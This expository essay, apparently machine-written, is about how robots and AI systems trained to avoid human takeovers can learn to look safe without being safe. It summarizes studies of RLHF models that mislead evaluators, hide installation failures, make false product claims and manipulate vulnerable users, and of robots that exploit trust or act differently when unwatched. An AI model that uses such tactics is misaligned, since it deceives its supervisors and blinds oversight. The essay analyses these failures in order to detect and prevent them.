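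The researchers also excluded everyone who had monitored the robot in three or fewer rounds, reasoning that they had seen too little of its behavior. The reported statistics imply that about 52 people remained. The exclusion makes the trust scores more meaningful, but it removes many of the people who had stopped watching, and the strategy depends on people no longer watching.

A person supervising the trust-aware robot comes to believe that it will get the job done, and in this study she was right because the robot's map was correct. Her belief about how it will do the job is less accurate, because she formed it by watching explicable plans, which the robot drops when she looks away. In the kitchen example, the arm would swing wide of the jar for the first week, then pass close to it once the woman had gone back to her email.

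Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is harmless only if the shortcuts are safe. They assume that the robot has the correct model of its task, and they consider aiming for complete trust acceptable only on that assumption. If the model might be wrong, they recommend that the planner assume a small chance that the robot will fail while nobody is watching, and penalize that failure heavily. With a suitable penalty, the robot would not lead people to trust it completely where they should stay alert. The danger they cite is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems.

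In the groups that did not use the trust-aware robot, people monitored an estimated 72% of rounds at the lowest level of trust and 23% at the highest. If 5 of every 100 shortcuts would fail and a supervisor stopped every failing one she watched, she would miss between 1 and 2 failures per 100 shortcuts at the lowest-trust monitoring rate and about 4 at the highest-trust rate. The cost formula would not stop the planner from scheduling these shortcuts for times when she isn't watching, because it assumes that an unwatched plan succeeds.

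### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of what happens when people judge a machine's behavior without seeing all of it. It covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People pick the better of two attempts, over many pairs, and the program trains a policy to produce attempts like the ones they prefer.

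An attempt has a true value, and it has the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the part she can see. If she rates it too highly, the difference is an overestimation error. If she rates it too low, the difference is an underestimation error. Averaged over a policy's attempts, this gives:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

J is the policy's true average value, and J_obs is the average value the evaluator perceives. E⁺ and E⁻ are the evaluator's average overestimation and underestimation. Given enough comparisons, standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs.

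Suppose this policy scores higher than the truly best one on J_obs but lower on J. The equation then implies that its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better because people overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that people underestimate it less. They proved that at least one of the two must occur if the same situation always looks the same to the evaluator.

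Deceptive inflation and overjustification can both occur in the running example of the kitchen counter. A collision is worth −10, and the woman assigns an expected value of −0.5 to a reach that looks sound. When the arm disguises a reach for the jar as a sound one, she overestimates its value by 9.5, which is deceptive inflation. A good but ambiguous reach is worth 0, but she values it at −3. Swinging out to the right reduces that underestimate from 3 to 0.5 but lengthens the path. If it lengthens the path too much, the curve is an overjustification.

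In Lang and colleagues' example of giving up reward to reveal information, a software agent installs two packages. A successful second installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent asks for a detailed report, which the user would rather not read. Suppose the second installation succeeds 90% of the time, success adds 5 to the reward, and a failure or a detailed report each subtracts 1. If the user thinks there is less than a 70% chance that a silent log means success, RLHF teaches the agent to produce the report, which is a case of overjustification. If she thinks the chance is higher, RLHF teaches the agent to skip the second installation, because the log looks the same as it would after a success and there is no risk of a visible failure. This is a case of deceptive inflation.

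The arm's exaggerated curve, like the agent's report, gives something up in order to be understood, but it can be worthwhile. The report only changes what the user thinks afterwards, whereas the curve can prevent a takeover, which would take the woman 2 units of effort. Lowering the chance of a takeover from 84% to 7% saves her about 1.5 units on average, so the curve is worthwhile only if it gives up less than that. A policy that exaggerates every movement, even when she has left the room, is probably overjustifying.

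In another of the paper's examples, the agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation looks like one it never attempted. A visible failure scores −5, and a hidden one scores −5 minus an extra penalty r for dishonesty. Under RLHF, hiding failures is the better strategy as long as the user puts the probability that a log with no error message conceals a failure below 5/(5 + r). If r is 5, honest logging is better only when she thinks concealment is more likely than not. Simulated agents switched strategies at the predicted threshold.

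The theorem doesn't apply directly to takeovers because it concerns people who compare finished attempts. A supervisor acts during an attempt and may prevent the failure that would have exposed the disguise. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between J and J_obs disappears if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. That fits the last row of the table for the kitchen example, where the disguise stops working once the woman knows how often such reaches fail. Real supervisors have to learn that failure rate while the policy is still changing.

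### Evidence from systems trained on approval

Language models have shown this kind of failure with real evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check each of a model's answers to questions about long texts and ten minutes to check each program it wrote. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted 65–70% of their wrong answers, up from 41–47%, and 48% of their faulty programs, up from 30%. Models trained on correctness misled people far less often, so the approval signal caused the problem.

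More recent studies found similar results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings given at the end of a conversation, before the customer had seen the product. Satisfaction rose during training, but customers ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. Collecting ratings after a simulated outcome greatly reduced the problem. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after training on immediate satisfaction, an assistant more often claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted. The rate rose from 12% to 68% when the assistant had information to the contrary, and from 21% to 85% when it had no information either way. The researchers found that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than lost track of it.

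Both studies used another language model in place of the human judge during training, and their assistants were small models from 2023 and 2024. But the explanation in *RLHS* applies closely to takeovers. A customer who rates the assistant too early has to rely on a prediction, which the assistant can influence. A supervisor deciding whether to take over always has to rely on a prediction too, because she has to act before she knows the outcome.

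*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that models' tendency to agree with users starts in the preference data and that training amplifies it. Its theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, though its experiments support the direction of the effect. If takeovers work similarly, a more accurate model of when people take over would not help, because it would reproduce their misjudgments more faithfully.

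A policy might also learn to mislead only some people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A robot that could tell its supervisors apart might likewise take more risks around the ones who seldom intervene, and results averaged over all supervisors could hide this.

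One well-known case involves a simulated robot hand that learned from people's comparisons, not from takeovers. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Amodei, Christiano and Ray described this work in 2017, and Lang and colleagues mention that evaluators misread the hand's movement.

No robot trained on real people's takeovers seems to have shown the same failure. The arms and cars that Luo, Li and their colleagues trained this way mostly succeeded in later tests, which policies that merely looked safe would not have done. But failures in those tasks were easy to see, since anyone can tell whether a peg is in its hole. The failures that Li and colleagues and Pronovost and colleagues found were also obvious, such as a car that drove toward the edge of the road and a lander that stayed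 away from the ground. None of these studies measured the risk that supervisors perceived separately from the real risk, so they could have missed less obvious cases in which a robot looked safer than it was.

### Legible motion specified by hand

Supporters of legible motion can reply that an engineer writes the formula for it, and takeovers never change that formula. The planner uses the formula to compute a curve from the robot's actual goal. A policy that chooses only the goal can therefore reduce takeovers only by choosing the jar less often, which is what the woman wants.

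This protection weakens if engineers use takeovers to choose the planner's settings. These include how far the hand may swing out, how attentive the observer is assumed to be, and how much to penalize paths near fragile things. Suppose the engineers try ten combinations and keep the one with the fewest takeovers. A combination that keeps the first half of every reach well away from glass might have the fewest, partly because it also makes reaches that end at the jar look harmless. The engineers would then be selecting for takeover avoidance themselves, with ten trials instead of thousands.

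The fixed formula for legibility also covers only the path of the hand, so a policy that controls the elbow or the grip can still learn to make those look safer than they are. A clear and truthful hand movement could even make a dangerous elbow movement harder to notice by drawing the woman's eyes away from it.

Misleading behavior can also arise in a robot that learns nothing from takeovers. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies robots that plan around people who assume that a robot's actions aren't meant to influence them. In one example, a person and a robot both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. They take turns over two rounds, with up to two plates per trip. If the person knows that the robot may be trying to influence her, and is fairly confident that carrying is easy for it, the robot brings all four plates.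 If she trusts it not to influence her, the robot brings one plate and stops, so she concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, while hers falls from 4 to 2. The planner found this strategy without a rule telling it to mislead her, because it could predict how her beliefs would change and its objective didn't reward keeping them true.

This influence is not always bad for the person. In a simulation where a robot and a person pushed a table toward a target, the robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person to do more of the pushing. Both ended up better off than when the robot helped from the start.

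Losey and Sadigh then had ten people balance a pendulum on a computer screen together with a robot. One version of the robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start of each trial to get the person to take over. With the misleading robot, people controlled the pendulum for significantly more of the time, and the pendulum stayed upright for less time. The researchers scripted the robot's behavior, so the experiment tested how people respond to it, not whether a planner would discover it.

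This robot's objective favored takeovers, whereas a robot trained to avoid them would gain by seeming more capable than it is. None of these studies tested such a robot, but it would also need a prediction of what the person will conclude and an objective that doesn't depend on whether she is right. Engineers can also use observer models deliberately to conceal a robot's goal, so writing the objective by hand is not enough to prevent a robot from misleading people. The legibility score does prevent this, within its limits, because it includes the robot's actual goal, which would be missing from a hand-written objective that included only the supervisor's likely reaction.

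The people in the pendulum study did not realize how little they understood. Both versions of the robot had the goal of keeping the pendulum upright, but participants' agreement that this was the goal fell from 5.60 on a seven-point scale with the helpful version to 3.45 with the misleading one. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot's goal did not differ significantly (5.45 and 5.05).

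## How to tell safer behavior from safer appearance

Counting takeovers doesn't show whether a robot has become easier to read or its failures have become harder to see. In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 100 runs in each of three styles. In each style, 80 runs would succeed without a supervisor and 20 would fail.

| Robot's behavior | Sound runs interrupted, of 80 | Faulty runs caught, of 20 | All takeovers | Missed failures | Correct decisions, of 100 |
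|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 16 | 40 | 4 | 72 |
| Informative | 8 | 18 | 26 | 2 | 90 |
| Only looks safe | 8 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 82 |

The behavior that only looks safe has the fewest takeovers but the most missed failures. It also scores higher than the original behavior on correct decisions, because sound runs outnumber faulty ones and every decision counts the same. With the kitchen example's penalties of 2 for a takeover and 10 for a broken jar, the total penalty is 120 for the original behavior, 72 for the informative behavior and 136 for the behavior that only looks safe.

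### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two kinds of event apart from how readily she acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies this theory to people who oversee AI systems. The paper also distinguishes between whether the relevant cues reach overseers in time and whether overseers can notice them.

In signal detection theory, each run gives the supervisor an impression of how dangerous it is, and she takes over when that impression passes her threshold. Impressions from sound runs form one bell curve, and those from faulty runs form another, centered at a higher level of danger. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centers in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for curves of equal width. The criterion, c, is how far her threshold lies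 above the midpoint between the centers, so it is negative when she is quick to take over and positive when she holds back.

d′ = z(share of faulty runs caught) − z(share of sound runs interrupted)

c = −½ × [z(share of faulty runs caught) + z(share of sound runs interrupted)]

The function z is the inverse of Φ in the takeover formula. Φ(0.842) is 0.80, so z(0.80) is 0.842. With the original behavior, the supervisor catches 80% of faulty runs and interrupts 30% of sound ones. Since z(0.30) is −0.524, her sensitivity is 1.37 and her criterion is −0.16. With the informative behavior, she catches 90% of faulty runs and interrupts 10% of sound ones, so her sensitivity is 2.56 and her criterion is 0. With the behavior that only looks safe, she catches 50% and interrupts 10%, so her sensitivity is 1.28 and her criterion is 0.64.

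The informative behavior nearly doubled her ability to tell faulty runs from sound ones. The behavior that only looks safe slightly reduced that ability, and takeovers fell because fewer runs of either kind alarmed her enough to act. The disguised arm in the kitchen is an extreme case. Before the woman noticed the disguise, she interrupted 9% of both good and bad reaches, compared with 84% of both for the ambiguous arm. Her sensitivity was zero with each arm, so the fall in takeovers came entirely from a change in her criterion.

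The calculated criterion can change even when the supervisor's threshold stays the same. If a robot makes all its runs look calmer, both curves shift down the scale, and the formula gives the same result as if the supervisor had become more tolerant.

Accuracy can also fall when sensitivity does not. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see the evidence of the error, and it stayed the same when the researchers added an account of how carefully the recommending assistant had checked its work. When this account was detailed, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, even though sensitivity rose from 2.42 to 2.66. The models became more suspicious and wrongly rejected 60% of correct recommendations, up from 39%. Human supervisors may well react differently, perhaps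 by relaxing, but the experiment shows that a description of good work can shift the criterion without helping anyone find errors.

Estimating sensitivity precisely takes many faulty runs. With only 20, the estimate for the informative behavior is 2.56, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 3.4, and the estimate for the original is 1.37, with an interval of about 0.7 to 2.1. These intervals overlap even though people catch more faults with the informative behavior and make a third as many needless interruptions.

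### Competence in the Yale experiment

In the Yale experiment, where a script fixed which attempts would fail, people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and interrupted 2.0% of its sound attempts. For the competent robot, the figures were 2.8% and 9.8%. On these figures, the robot's competence made people readier to interrupt (the criterion was 0.42 for the incompetent robot and −0.31 for the competent one) but hardly changed how well they told failures from sound attempts (sensitivity was about 3.26 and 3.20).

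According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on how common faults are and how bad each kind of error is. If the two errors are equally bad, the best criterion is about −0.34 for a robot that fails 75% of the time and 0.34 for one that fails 25% of the time. People did nearly the opposite, holding back with the robot that usually failed.

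The two rates of missed failures may be mislabeled, though, and swapping them reverses the conclusion. The sensitivities become 3.96 for the incompetent robot and 2.50 for the competent one, while both criteria fall close to zero (0.07 and 0.04). Competence would then have changed how well people told failures from normal behavior, not how readily they took over. A competent robot's faults might be harder to spot because people see fewer of them, but the experiment didn't test this.

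These values all come from group averages, and a sensitivity calculated this way can differ from the average of individual sensitivities. The averages also hide a lot of variation, since needless interruptions of the competent robot had a mean of 9.8% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Each person saw only 16 sound attempts by the incompetent robot, and there was about one interruption of these attempts for every three people. Wang and colleagues could check the result by fitting each person's sensitivity and criterion in a single statistical model of the individual trials.

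### Finding out whether a takeover was needed

This arithmetic requires knowing which runs were faulty. Researchers can plant faults, as in the Yale experiment, but they have to plant them often to keep the experiment short, and frequent faults change how people behave. Suppose a supervisor has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a missed fault is a hundred times as bad as a needless takeover. If 20% of runs are faulty, her best threshold catches about 99% of the faults. If one run in a thousand is faulty, it catches about 65%. Her sensitivity is the same in both cases, but in the second she has more sound runs to avoid interrupting. Miss rates from a laboratory may therefore be far too low for a robot that rarely fails. Sensitivity should carry over better, provided that she stays as attentive through hundreds of uneventful runs.

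When a person takes over from a driverless car, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how the driverless-car company Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel.

The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Waymo feeds the recorded sensor data to the software the car was running that day and works out the path the car would have taken without the takeover. A newer version would have been misleading, because engineers had already improved it using those same takeovers. Waymo then checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.

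Vehicles can overlap in the simulation even if they would not have collided on the road. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, but the operator takes over and maintains speed. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation without the takeover, the car slows and the recorded vehicle drives into the back of it, though a real driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions, which includes their reaction time and how hard they can brake or swerve. If the vehicles still touch, analysts estimate how severe the impact would have been.

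Of all takeovers, 27 led to simulated contact, which was less than 0.1% of the total. This implies more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. Most were not precautionary, because Waymo counts every switch out of automated mode and only a tiny fraction were related to safety. Contact is also a narrow standard for failure because it excludes near misses, which Waymo examines separately.

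Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", and one of their cases shows why. Late at night, a car was coming toward the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stops and the other car hits it at 29 mph. The analysts had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed a more alert driver, the takeover might have counted as unnecessary. Waymo says in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to decide whether a car is ready.

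The same method could sort takeovers of the kitchen arm, but the simulation would need to include objects the arm failed to detect. If engineers build the simulated counter from only what the arm detected, a glass jar that it missed will not be there. The simulated hand will reach the cup without hitting anything, and the takeover that saved the jar will be recorded as precautionary. A separate camera, or a person who lists what was on the counter, would prevent this.

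Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, worked entirely in simulation, so they could measure whether help was useful instead of guessing from a log of one outcome. They took 40 situations that an exploring robot had been in and ran each one twice, once with a simulated person's help and once without. With help, the robot explored 7.7 square meters more on average.

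### California's disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public figures on takeovers came from the disengagement reports that California required from companies testing self-driving cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026) released the last annual set in February 2026, reporting more than 9 million test miles over twelve months. Under new rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, companies no longer have to file these reports.

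In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that the reports included "precautionary or routine interventions" and did not provide "meaningful safety insights". Companies had also complained that the reports were burdensome. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reproduces the old definition, which was meant to cover only technical failures and takeovers that safety required. But a test driver who can't tell what the car is about to do will usually believe that safety requires her to act, so precautionary takeovers could meet the definition too.

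Companies now report takeovers in which a test driver responded to a system failure, along with miles driven, hard braking and cars that got stuck in traffic lanes. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, according to the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. Whether or not anyone in the car felt alarmed, a braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

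The change removes a number that was easy to misread, but outsiders still lack the simulated continuations that would have made it useful. They also can no longer see how often test drivers interrupt a car that is driving well. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. A car that is working normally but misjudges a gap may not qualify, so some necessary takeovers could disappear from the public record along with the precautionary ones.

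### Keeping information apart from approval

Designers can also make it harder for a robot to gain by looking safe, for example by keeping the legibility objective separate from the takeover penalty. Engineers would fit the observer model to people's guesses about the robot's goal, never to their takeovers, and freeze it before training the policy. They would then compare settings on runs that include known faults and keep the one with the highest sensitivity. In the invented example, this method selects the informative behavior, while choosing the setting with the fewest takeovers selects the behavior that only looks safe.

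No experiment seems to have compared a robot trained on the two objectives separately with one trained on them combined, so the argument for separating them relies on the reasoning about disguised reaches. RIFT partly addresses this by keeping the new policy close to an earlier one, but it has no term for what the supervisor understands.

The two are easy to mix by accident. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that a trustworthy robot needs separate evidence that it is safe, that people can anticipate it, and that they have an accurate idea of its abilities. Their legibility score, like Dragan and colleagues', uses the robot's actual goal. But they also propose estimating how predictable a path is from demonstrations and interventions together:

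Estimated predictability ∝ (how likely people are to demonstrate the path) × (probability that nobody intervenes)

If people demonstrate two paths equally often, and supervisors interrupt one 9% of the time and the other 84% of the time, the first is rated nearly six times as predictable under this estimate. Supervisors may have let the first path continue because they expected it, or because it hid a fault. The demonstrations offer some protection against mistaking a hidden fault for predictability, since few people asked to show a reach for the jar would disguise it as a reach for the cup. Pagliarani and colleagues call the estimate a proxy and recommend checking it against how well people anticipate the robot. That check would reveal such a disguise, as long as the test included reaches for the jar.

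### Asking for help

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest that a robot should yield or ask when its motion can't make its intention clear. A robot that asks whenever it is unsure of the goal, or of what its cameras show, gives the supervisor less reason to intervene on suspicion alone, but it can also wear her out with questions.

*Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that limits how often a robot asks its supervisor for help. The robot asks when several copies of its policy disagree about what to do, which suggests that the situation is new, or when it estimates a high risk of failing the task. The method sets the thresholds for disagreement and risk to stay within a limit on the supervisor's time. In a test, ten people played a memory game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed more of their work, the people did better at the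 game, and supervision took less effort than with the next-best methods. However, the risk estimate does not measure the risk of hurting anyone.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained a robot to ask for help only when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be able to help. It learned from how the explored area changed after past interventions, so an interruption was rewarded only if the robot then explored more. Twenty people each supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the photographs it took of objects.

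| Measure | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The fixed rule asked for help when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. With learned requests, the robot asked less often and explored more, and people found the work easier, but more than a third of those requests still led to no useful help. Trust did not differ significantly between the two methods. The study did not count needless interventions that people made without a request, so it doesn't show whether asking prevents precautionary takeovers.

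Designers could make a robot look cautious by having it ask about trivial things. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends publishing together how often the robot asks, how often it succeeds, and how engineers calibrated the detector that triggers its questions. It would also help to know how many times the robot failed without asking first.

### Critical states

A supervisor can also learn about a robot before she has to watch it. Huang and colleagues propose showing people how a policy acts in its critical states, the situations where its choice matters most. They compute how critical a state is by comparing the best action with the average one:

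Criticality of s = max Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions

Q(s, a) is the policy's estimate of how well things will turn out if it takes action a in state s. If the arm has four possible movements and none comes near the jar, all four have a value of 0 and the criticality is 0. If three of the four would hit the jar, for a penalty of 10 each, the average value is −7.5 and the criticality is 7.5.

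To test the idea, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car along a simulated highway. The policies crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640. But the second had much less training and failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. Sixty people learned about both policies from a one-minute video, randomly chosen states or ten critical states. They then looked at pictures of traffic and rated how likely they would be to take control.

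Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They were also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy. Informative behavior should produce both fewer takeovers and better discrimination. But people rated still pictures rather than deciding whether to stop a moving car. The study also compared two policies rather than sound and faulty runs of the same policy, so it did not measure sensitivity in the sense used above.

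An earlier experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong was less encouraging. Participants who had seen the policy act correctly in its critical states tended to leave it in control when little was at stake, but almost half still said they would take over in situations similar to those critical states. Seeing the right action once may not be enough to reassure someone when a mistake would have serious consequences.

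It is hard to make a robot look safer than it is by showing its critical states, because a fixed rule selects them regardless of whether viewers approve. But the rule depends on the policy's own estimates. If the arm has never learned that glass breaks, moving toward the jar won't appear among its critical states, and the woman has to notice that it is missing. In the Pong experiment, people who saw a set with a critical state missing did not trust the policy significantly less than people who saw a correct set. Huang and colleagues suggest adding examples where viewers are likely to draw the wrong conclusion. Someone who knows the kitchen could list the dangerous situations without consulting the policy, and the woman could watch what the arm does in each.
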